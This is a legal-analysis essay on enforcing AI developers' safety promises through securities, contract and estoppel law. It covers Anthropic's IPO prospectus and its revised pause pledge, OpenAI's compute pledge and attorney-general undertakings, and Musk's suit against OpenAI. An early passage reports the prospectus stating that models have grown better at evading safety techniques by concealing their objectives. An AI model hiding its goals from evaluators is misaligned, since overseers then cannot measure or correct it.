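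Anthropic seems to have dealt with the most obvious application. Its warning that models might gain access to other companies' systems would have been misleading on its own, because some already had. But the prospectus also refers to the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times. Its account of the FTC investigation similarly keeps the warning about future regulatory action from being misleading.

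Whether other warnings are misleading depends on facts that only the company knows. Anthropic states in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and warns that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. If the company's researchers had already concluded that their tests were less reliable, "may" would have the same defect as Facebook's "could". The warning about developing models too quickly to evaluate them would be misleading if Anthropic had already released a model before finishing its evaluations. Nothing public shows that either happened.

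The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives at around the time of the filing. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* described the demand as a move beyond collecting documents. The registration statement took effect more than three weeks after Anthropic published it, so the company had time to add the demand if it was material. But a company that has already disclosed an investigation does not necessarily have to report every step in it.

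### A promise on the first day of trading

Anthropic published a message from Amodei as its shares began trading. He wrote that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

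The message sounds firmer than the prospectus, which thezvi reads as making pacing conditional on the rest of the industry. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic could refuse to slow the frontier on its own but still delay a particular model until it considered that model safe. An investor who read only the message might reasonably expect a stronger commitment.

Section 11 does not cover the message, because the message came after the registration statement took effect. Rule 10b-5 does, but a plaintiff would have to prove that Amodei didn't mean what he wrote or was reckless about it. Anthropic also decides how much confidence is enough. The best evidence against Anthropic would be an internal document that set a release date regardless of the test results. The parties might also dispute whether a message on listing day was made "in connection with" the offering. If it was,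 the 1995 Act would not protect it as a forecast.

Investors could also sue Anthropic for keeping its safety promise. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. A long pause would leave it paying for computers that it was not fully using. If the share price then collapsed, shareholders might sue if the prospectus had understated how readily the company would pause. Securities law gives a developer a reason to tell investors plainly what would make it pause and what that might cost, but it does not favour caution or speed.

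### Whose losses count

Investors can recover money they lost, usually only after the share price has fallen. If investors never found out that a developer had skipped its promised tests, or didn't care, they would have no loss to claim. People endangered by an untested model cannot sue under these laws unless they also bought or sold the shares. Massey's $265 million went to shareholders, while the families of the dead miners had to rely on separate settlements.

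Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering risks to the public. Anthropic's existing prospectus treats harm to outsiders mainly as a threat to the business. A judgment for investors would also be worth least after the worst disasters, because a company without enough money to compensate victims could not pay shareholders either. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

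The threat of Section 11 liability may still lead someone to check safety claims before anything goes wrong. Underwriters have to investigate a prospectus to protect themselves, so their lawyers should ask for evidence to support a claim that outsiders test every model. Few others outside a developer have both a financial reason to check such a claim and the leverage to demand the records.

Shareholders have little power to enforce safety promises by other means. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Delaware law lets holders of 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against its public purpose. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At the offering price, that was about 24,000 Anthropic shares. But courts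 must generally accept a balance chosen by informed and disinterested directors, so such a suit would probably help only if the board had ignored safety altogether.

### The untested model in a prospectus and on a website

Suppose the company in the running example had put its sentence, "outside experts will test every new frontier model before release", in its prospectus, but had already decided to release its next model without outside testing when the registration statement took effect. Buyers who could trace their shares to the offering would have a strong Section 11 claim. They would not need to prove that whoever wrote the sentence knew about the decision. The share price would still need to have fallen below the offering price, and the company could argue that the missing test had not caused the fall.

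If the company changed its plans a year later, the Section 11 claim would probably fail, because the sentence was an honest statement of those plans when investors bought. A present-tense version, "outside experts test every new frontier model", would be easier to disprove, because one earlier release without an outside test would make it false.

Section 11 does not normally cover a statement that appears only on a company's website, because web pages are not part of the registration statement unless the company incorporates them. Anthropic has such a page, updated on 23 July, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026). Investors could sue over such a page under Rule 10b-5 if the company knowingly or recklessly made a false claim on it and the share price fell when the truth came out. They might be able to disprove a claim that the company is "meeting"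 a commitment, but it would be much harder to disprove that it is "working towards" one.

The SEC could sue over the website sentence even if the share price had not moved. It would still have to show that outside testing was important to investors. That may be easier than showing it mattered to people choosing a chatbot, because an untested model can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a ban, and Anthropic warns investors about such consequences in its prospectus.

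## Contract and reliance: from Walmart's supplier code to Musk v. OpenAI

Securities law compensates people who lost money on shares because of a false statement. Contract law seems to suit safety commitments better, since they are mostly promises about the future, and contract law can hold a company to a promise even if the company made it sincerely and later changed its mind. But courts have rarely let people enforce a promise that a company made to the general public.

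### When a promise binds

A contract needs agreement, which usually means that one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. The terms have to be clear enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. Each side also has to give something in exchange, such as money, work or a promise not to do something it was free to do.

A company can make a contract with strangers through an advertisement. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case reported in 1893, the maker of a supposed flu remedy advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used it as directed and still caught flu. Louisa Carlill bought the remedy, used it and fell ill. The company had to pay because the advertisement named a sum and set out exactly how to earn it. A developer that publishes the terms of a reward for reporting flaws in its models, as the White House commitments envisage, has probably made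 the same kind of offer. A researcher who met the terms could sue for the reward, but could not make the developer keep the programme open.

Promissory estoppel does not require an exchange. The company must have made a clear promise that it should have expected someone to act on, and the claimant must have reasonably acted on it and been left worse off. The court must also find that refusing to enforce the promise would be unjust. In England the doctrine is normally only a defence, for example for a tenant sued for full rent after the landlord agreed to accept less. A British claimant could therefore hardly use it to sue over the Seoul commitments.

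Some of the White House and Seoul commitments are definite enough for a contract, but only the companies promise to do anything. A plaintiff might argue that the American government gave something in exchange by holding off on regulation. A promise to hold off can count as consideration, but the Biden administration made no such promise.

Contract law also does not enforce a promise if the company can decide whether to perform it. The discretion that developers kept over the Seoul promise to stop would therefore count against enforcing that promise under contract law too.

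Under promissory estoppel, the main difficulty is finding someone who relied on the commitments. Ypsilanti, a township in Michigan, lost a case that was much stronger than any based on the commitments made in Washington or Seoul, because it had given the company tax reductions and the AI developers received none. It granted the reductions in the 1980s for General Motors' Willow Run car plant, after the company had said that its investment would maintain jobs there if demand was favourable. General Motors later decided to move the work to Texas. In 1993 a judge blocked the move on the basis of promissory estoppel, but an appeals court reversed him the same year. The court reasoned that companies seeking tax reductions routinely talk about jobs, and that the township should not have mistaken such talk for a promise.

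### Walmart's code for its suppliers

Someone who is not a party to a contract can enforce it as a third-party beneficiary if the parties meant to give them that right. Factory workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua tried to use this rule against Walmart in 2005.

Walmart wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992 and included it in its supply contracts. The code required suppliers to follow local law and industry standards on pay, hours, forced labour and child labour. Walmart also stated in the code that it "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection," to monitor compliance. The workers alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, that factories coached workers on what to tell inspectors, and that Walmart pressed its inspectors for favourable reports. They also claimed that the low prices and short deadlines Walmart set for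 suppliers forced them to break the code.

The Ninth Circuit assumed all of this was true and still dismissed the case. Gould (2009), in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, explained that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect the factories without taking on a duty to do so. The sentence about inspections came under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the code set out consequences for suppliers that broke the rules but none for Walmart if it failed to inspect. The suppliers had made their promises about working conditions to Walmart, so the workers could not sue Walmart when the suppliers broke them.

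This weakens claims that rely on the word "will" in an AI developer's safety framework. Walmart's sentence was as firm as most of the Seoul text, but the court read it in context. A developer's lawyer could point out that a typical framework also sets no penalty for the company and allows it to change its approach.

The workers also argued, independently of the contracts, that once Walmart had begun to inspect factories, it had to do so carefully. The court replied that any inspections were gratuitous and created no duty to protect the workers. A court could reject Florida's negligence claim against OpenAI, which alleges that the company voluntarily assumed a duty of care, for the same reason, although the Walmart decision applied California law and does not bind Florida's courts.

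Members of the public might not be able to enforce even a signed contract between a developer and the government. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and employ people in a poor part of Los Angeles and had allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court did not let the residents sue, because the government had meant to benefit the neighbourhood as a whole and had not given each resident a right to enforce the agreement. Everyone on earth benefits if developers test their models for biological risks, so a court would be even less likely to find that the parties meant to let each beneficiary sue.

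California's current test for whether someone outside a contract can sue under it comes from *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), in which an employee tried to sue her employer's payroll company and lost. She had to show that she would benefit from the contract between the two companies, that benefiting her was one of its motivating purposes, and that letting her sue would fit its objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. If a hospital's contract with an AI developer required outside testing, a patient might meet the first requirement and possibly the second. The third would be difficult to meet because commercial contracts commonly include a clause denying rights to anyone but the parties.

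### Passengers who had not read the policy

Customers are in a better position than factory workers, because they have a contract with the company. But a promise on the company's website may not be part of that contract. Several courts considered this question in 2004 and 2005, after U.S. airlines gave passengers' data to government projects on aviation security.

Northwest Airlines gave NASA data on millions of passengers who had flown between July and September 2001. Northwest's privacy policy told passengers they were "in complete control" of the use of their information, according to EFF (2004), a digital rights group. Passengers sued when the transfer became public in January 2004. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed their claims that June, partly because they could not show they had read the policy (Out-Law News, *Data sharing lawsuit dismissed because privacy policy unread*).

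A federal court in North Dakota reached the same result in a separate case. Internet Library, a digest of internet decisions, quotes the court as saying that "broad statements of company policy" on a website did not create a contract. The passengers had also failed to allege that they had read the policy before providing their information, or that they had suffered any loss from its disclosure.

JetBlue's passengers came closer to succeeding. The airline had passed their data to Torch Concepts, a contractor working on a Defense Department project, and its spokeswoman admitted that this had violated its privacy policy (Pinsent Masons' *JetBlue gets passenger privacy case thrown out*). The passengers also claimed to have relied on the policy when they booked. The court in New York still dismissed their contract claim in 2005, because they had received the flights they paid for and could not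 show that the loss of privacy had caused them an economic loss.

Goldman (2005), in *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim*, found the court's reasoning correct as far as it went but the result unsettling. A breach of privacy rarely costs the victim money, so the ruling would leave people unable to enforce most of the privacy policies that protect them. He suggested promissory estoppel as an alternative, since the passengers said they had relied on express promises. But a judge who found no loss under contract law might also find no injustice to remedy.

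One court did let the passengers' contract claim proceed, according to Holland & Knight (2006). But a California federal court later held in a data breach case that Delta's published privacy policy was not a contract (Manatt's *Court Holds Delta’s Privacy Policy Isn’t a Contract*). Companies have also started to disclaim contracts in the policies themselves. JetBlue's *Privacy Policy* now states that it "is not a contract" and that the airline may change it at any time.

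A chatbot subscriber would face the same three problems. The terms of service usually include a clause making them the whole agreement, which would exclude a separate page about safety testing. Few subscribers have read that page. A subscriber whose chatbot worked normally would also struggle to show a loss. Under consumer law, a Californian subscriber might at least recover the extra money they paid because of the safety promise, whereas in contract they would first have to show that the promise was part of the deal.

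### One phone call to Oregon and two notices to teenagers

A promise to a specific person is much easier to enforce. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted nude photographs of her on fake Yahoo profiles, and strangers began to contact her. She wrote to Yahoo repeatedly over about three months. The day before a local news programme was due to cover the story, Yahoo's director of communications phoned her and promised to "personally walk the statements over" to the department that removed unauthorised profiles. The profiles stayed up, and Barnes sued.

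Yahoo relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Ninth Circuit rejected Barnes's claim that Yahoo had been careless in removing the profiles, because removing content is part of a publisher's work. But it let her promissory estoppel claim go ahead, because that claim concerned Yahoo's failure to keep its promise, and making a promise is separate from doing what was promised. The court added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough to support the claim. Barnes had a named executive's promise to do a specific task, which gave her a reason to stop pursuing the matter elsewhere.

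*Estate of Bride v. Yolo* tested whether this reasoning extends to promises made to every user. Yolo was an anonymous messaging app for teenagers that reached ten million users with a staff of no more than ten. It told new users that it would ban them for "any inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Four teenagers received threatening and sexually abusive messages through the app. One of them, Carson Bride, searched for ways to unmask the senders and killed himself in June 2020. His mother wrote to Yolo several times and never received a real answer.

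In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the families' misrepresentation claims in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc*. Siler (2024) wrote that Section 230 does not immunize internet companies "from breaking their promises". Advocates of enforcing AI safety commitments could easily overstate this decision, because the court ruled only that Section 230 did not block the claims. It left open whether Yolo had made the families an enforceable promise.

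In 2026 the trial court decided that it had not. Yolo had stopped defending itself by then, which usually makes it easy for a plaintiff to win. The judge still refused to give judgment for the families in March, and he dismissed the case in May (Goldman, 2026, *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*; for the dismissal, see also Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying*).

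The judge reasoned that words such as "inappropriate" and "harassing" were too subjective to enforce. The judge also found that Yolo had addressed its warnings to bullies, not their victims, and that the victims had not been justified in relying on them. Goldman, who had criticised the 2024 decision, thinks this outcome was inevitable. But the families may appeal, and another judge might well conclude that Yolo, which marketed its app to teenagers, knew victims would read the same notices as bullies.

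The judge's point about conditions matters most for AI. He contrasted Yolo's notices with the claim that a moisturiser is "oil-free", which is either true or false. Yolo had promised to act only if someone behaved badly enough, so a court would first have to decide how bad the behaviour had to be. Safety frameworks often contain similar conditional promises. A promise to pause if a model can provide serious help with a biological weapon depends on what counts as serious help. A promise that outside experts will test every new frontier model has no such condition, although there could still be disagreement about which models are frontier models.

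A very general assurance is weaker still. In a later case, the Ninth Circuit treated a dating app's statement about a "safe and secure environment" as a description of its moderation policy, not a promise. Goldman contrasts that case with Yolo in *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*.

### Elon Musk and OpenAI's founding promises

Unlike these plaintiffs, Elon Musk had a long private correspondence with the people whose promises he wanted to enforce. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In June of that year, Sam Altman had emailed him a plan for an AI laboratory in which safety would be a first-class requirement, and Musk had replied that he agreed with all of it. OpenAI's founding documents then committed it to work for the public benefit rather than anyone's private gain.

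Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, for breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other things. He alleged that he and the other founders had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would develop advanced AI as a nonprofit, for humanity's benefit, and share the technology openly unless safety required otherwise. He had no signed document of that name and pieced the agreement together from emails and the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI denied that the agreement existed. Musk withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, so no court decided whether those emails made a contract.

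In August 2024 Musk sued again, this time in federal court, with a longer list of claims that included fraud and racketeering. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She thought the question of whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust could go either way. OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late, but she refused to dismiss the case or decide it without a trial, because Musk's account of events put his claims within the time limit (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*).

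By the trial in spring 2026, the contract and estoppel claims were no longer part of the case. Musk's main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust requires a charity to use a gift for the donor's purpose. He also claimed that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted OpenAI's for-profit arm to pay the nonprofit more than $130 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

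On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Those dates are based on when he filed the federal lawsuit, in August 2024, rather than the state case he had withdrawn, so dropping that case may have lost him about five months. Musk said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but Gold and Delouya report that the jury found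 he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

Musk complained afterwards that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). He is right that nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. But OpenAI had given the jury other reasons to reject his case, arguing that his donations came with no condition that it stay a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it. The jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

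Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when. In July, International Business Times described a separate appeal, in a trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI. No appeals court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's founding promises.

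The time limit is a problem for other safety promises too, because companies often abandon them gradually. A developer might cut its outside testing a little each year, and by the time anyone is confident that it has broken its promise, a judge may decide that they should have noticed earlier. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract. Even if the White House commitments counted as a written contract, the time to sue over a report missing since autumn 2023 would run out in autumn 2027.

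### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

While Musk's case awaited trial, OpenAI made promises that were much easier to enforce. It wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. The nonprofit that controlled the subsidiary was a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities, could each have sued to block the plan.

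In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection based on its commitments. In exchange for being able to restructure, OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and on who controls the company.

| Undertaking | Plainest breach |
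|---|---|
| The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Giving investors that power |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns | A safety decision that the minutes justify by profit |
| The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Releasing a model after the committee has said no |
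| The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair may observe its meetings | Making the chair a director of the company |
| The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance | Making such a change without telling them |

These undertakings have most of what the White House commitments lack: identifiable recipients, an exchange and several terms that a court could apply without expert evidence on AI. An attorney general could argue that they form a contract. Even if a judge disagreed, the attorneys general could still use their authority over charities, which does not depend on an exchange. They can also demand documents before they sue.

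But only the attorneys general are well placed to enforce the undertakings. These do not appear to give customers or the public any right to sue, and after *Martinez* a court would be reluctant to infer one. The next attorney general of either state may also be less interested in AI or closer to the company.

The committee's power to halt a release also has the same weakness as Walmart's right of inspection, which is that the holder has no duty to use it. If the committee never halted a release, even of models that alarmed OpenAI's own staff, it would not obviously have broken any of these terms. An attorney general would have to argue that its members had neglected their duties to the charity, which is harder than showing that the company ignored an order.

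The undertakings also do not specify how OpenAI must test its models. Bonta's 2026 complaint opens with the company's public assurances rather than the memorandum. The memorandum would have been more useful to him if the committee had ordered OpenAI to stop the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack and the company had continued them.

### Customers who put safety in the contract

A business customer can avoid most of these obstacles by writing the promise into its own contract. A hospital that pays for a model gives something in exchange, and both sides have signed, so it does not need to prove that it relied on a web page. Banks and hospitals already do something similar with data security by requiring suppliers to provide independent audit reports and tell them about breaches.

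The drafting of the clause matters more than the principle. A clause stating that the developer "maintains a safety framework" would be nearly useless, because the developer could weaken the framework the next day and still comply. The customer should attach a dated version and require notice, and preferably its consent, before any change that reduces testing. If the customer wants a duty to test, the contract should say so, rather than grant only a right to inspect, as Walmart's code did. "The developer shall not supply a new model to the customer until an independent evaluator has tested it for the risks listed below" leaves much less room for argument.

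Even then, damages are the weak point. A court would normally try to put the hospital where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. If the untested model had caused no harm, the hospital might claim the difference in value between a tested model and an untested one, or the cost of having someone else test it. Either could be hard to calculate, and standard terms often cap a supplier's liability at what the customer has paid over the past year. The parties can agree on the amount of damages in advance, and a court will usually enforce that amount if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

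The right to end the contract is probably worth more to the customer than damages. A developer with a thousand business customers might not fear a claim from any one of them, but it would hesitate to give them all a reason to leave at once. The threat depends on customers having another supplier to turn to and being able to find out about a breach. A clause requiring the developer to give them the evaluator's report before each release would let them find out.

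Only large customers can demand such terms. A government department or a cloud company that resells a developer's models may have the leverage, but a small clinic will have to accept the standard contract. A customer can refuse to use an untested model, but its contract will rarely let it stop the developer from releasing that model to everyone else.

### Who could sue over the missing test

In the running example, the answer depends on who wants to sue and where they read the sentence "outside experts will test every new frontier model before release".

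A hospital with the sentence in its contract would have a good claim. The company might dispute whether the model was a frontier model, but it could not plausibly deny making a promise. If the hospital had only asked about testing before signing, and a sales director had emailed the same sentence in reply, the contract might exclude the email by stating that it contained the whole agreement. The hospital could then try promissory estoppel. Like Cecilia Barnes, it would have a specific promise from a named person, and it could prove reliance if it had turned down a rival that did use outside testers. But courts are reluctant to use the doctrine to add a promise to a contract that covers the same subject.

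An ordinary subscriber who saw the sentence on the company's website would probably lose, for the same reasons the airline passengers did. Someone who had never used the model would have no claim under contract or estoppel, even if a stranger had used it to harm them. They could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that its failure to arrange the test caused their injury.

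## When a commitment lapses: Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's compute pledge

A hospital with a dated safety promise in its contract can hold the developer to it even if the developer later regrets it. Few public promises come with that protection. A commitment lapses when it ends in practice, and that can happen in three ways:

- In an announced revision, the company publishes new terms and tells people what has changed.
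- In silent non-performance, the company leaves the promise standing but stops keeping it.
- In a silent rewording, the company deletes or alters the promise without drawing attention to the change.

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI is alleged to have broken its 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research without announcing any change. Silently abandoning a commitment carries much more legal risk than announcing the change, but only if somebody finds out.

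### Three versions of a promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards, and committed the company to pause development or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the most demanding safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

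The pledge changed in two steps. The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent stopgaps, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
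| Competitors are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency such as a reckless rogue state | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards, and would admit the overall risk | The main reason for the new design |
| Publishing a change | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

The two situations in the 2026 version concern models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary. But if even one close rival lacks strong safety measures, neither condition holds, and Anthropic has no duty to delay.

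Anthropic later clarified in a note (2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is, with or without a policy.

In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, and to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". The promise to publish reports is firmer, and an outsider can check whether Anthropic has kept to the timetable.

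### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

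Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

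Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when rivals keep going. Anthropic seemed to agree in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge when keeping it had started to look burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps of several years.

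Karnofsky defends the change on its merits and says Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not adopt them. That fairly describes the 2025 version of the policy, but the 2023 exception was much narrower. It covered emergencies such as a rogue state heading for imminent catastrophe, and it required Anthropic to consult governments first.

But Anthropic did not break the pledge. There is no public evidence that it reached the point where it had to pause and continued anyway. It changed the rule first, published the new version and explained why.

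### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead it. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and research teams compete for it.

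Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. Its report cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. Florida alleges in its lawsuit that the actual share was 1% to 2%.

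Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In July 2024, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work over several years. It added that the commitment had always covered the whole company, not one team.

The original announcement offers some support for that, since it mentioned that other teams would contribute. But the answer also changed the 2023 promise from research on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning making it pursue the goals people intend, to "safety", which could include filtering abusive messages out of ChatGPT. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it has kept either version.

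Even with the figures, a court would have trouble deciding whether OpenAI broke its pledge. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total has since grown tenfold, that amount is only 2% of what the company has now. A plaintiff would therefore have to show which total Florida's 1% to 2% is a share of. The pledge also had no yearly minimum, and Fortune's sources said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could claim that most of it was not due until near the end of the four-year period, in July 2027. Disbanding the team makes that claim hard to believe but does not disprove it.

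### Changes that few readers would notice

Silent rewording is the hardest kind of lapse to study, because people discover it only by comparing old and new texts. One of Anthropic's smaller promises lapsed in nearly this way. In 2023 the company committed to define its tests for the fourth safety level before training any model at the third. It rewrote the policy in October 2024, but its log of the "most notable changes" did not mention this promise. Anthropic did not record its decision to drop the promise until the March 2025 log. Two months later, it applied its third-level safeguards to a model for the first time.

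A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its promises without saying so. The March log did disclose the decision, so "quietly" is fairer than "secretly". But anyone who relied on the October log alone would have had no reason to doubt the promise.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security commitment by changing a footnote. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its third-level security had to stop, while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic announced this as a minor revision. A customer who read the footnotes and worried about a skilled employee stealing the model might have disagreed.

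### Deception after the promise has gone

A deception case usually requires a claim that the company is still making. Anthropic's policy has not contained the old pause pledge since 24 February 2026, and the new policy gives readers no reason to expect an unconditional pause.

Old web pages are a possible exception. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. If a page like that stays online without a date or a note that the pledge has ended, it could mislead a business customer checking Anthropic's safety record. But a regulator would probably ask for a correction before suing, because the page would be so easy to fix.

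The change might also harm people who had acted on the old promise. The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Gateway Learning, which applied a new privacy policy to data that parents had already handed over. A bank that signed a three-year contract with Anthropic in January 2026 because of the pause pledge would be in a similar position. But the FTC would struggle to call the bank's loss a substantial injury. Gateway's customers had lost control of their data, while the bank would have lost only an assurance about what Anthropic would do in a situation that had not arisen.

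A more ambitious claim would be that the pledge misled people from the start. Karnofsky wrote that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He was giving his personal views and joined the company full-time only in 2025, so this is not an admission by Anthropic, but it would help to show how a reasonable reader understood the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an independent research centre, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause. Anthropic would point to the passages in that version about how it would update the policy, and would ask for evidence that the pledge influenced a purchase.

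OpenAI is more exposed on this route. It repeated its pledge in 2024, after the reports that it had broken the pledge, and is not known to have withdrawn it. If internal records showed that safety work had received far less than 20%, a state attorney general could argue that the company was still making a false claim. Materiality would again be the weak point, although a reader of OpenAI's 2024 answer might take the 20% figure as a sign of how seriously the whole company treats safety.

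### Duties to correct and to update

Investors can also argue from a company's silence about an old statement, which can sometimes break securities law. If a company later discovers that a statement was false when made, it may have a duty to correct it while investors are still relying on it. Courts broadly accept this duty.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but later became false. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the court in Chicago accepted a duty to correct statements that were false when made, but rejected any duty to update. Two years earlier, the court in New York had taken a different view in a case about Time Warner. The company had told the market it was looking for partners to help reduce its debt, while privately considering a sale of new shares that would hurt existing shareholders. The court let investors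 sue over its failure to mention the alternative.

A case about Quaker Oats is a closer match for a pledge that contains a number. The company had published a guideline for keeping its debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of its capital. It then negotiated to buy Snapple, a drinks company, and the purchase raised the figure to about 80%. In 1997 the appeals court in Philadelphia let investors sue Quaker for not updating the guideline while it prepared the deal. Even courts that recognise a duty to update tend to limit it to statements this specific. The appeals court for California does not appear to have settled whether the duty exists.

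Anthropic's pause pledge raises no such problem, because the company announced the revision in February and the public bought its shares in November. OpenAI's compute pledge is a better test. If executives never meant to provide the computing power, the statement was false when made in July 2023, and an investor could allege fraud. If they meant it and later changed their minds, the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

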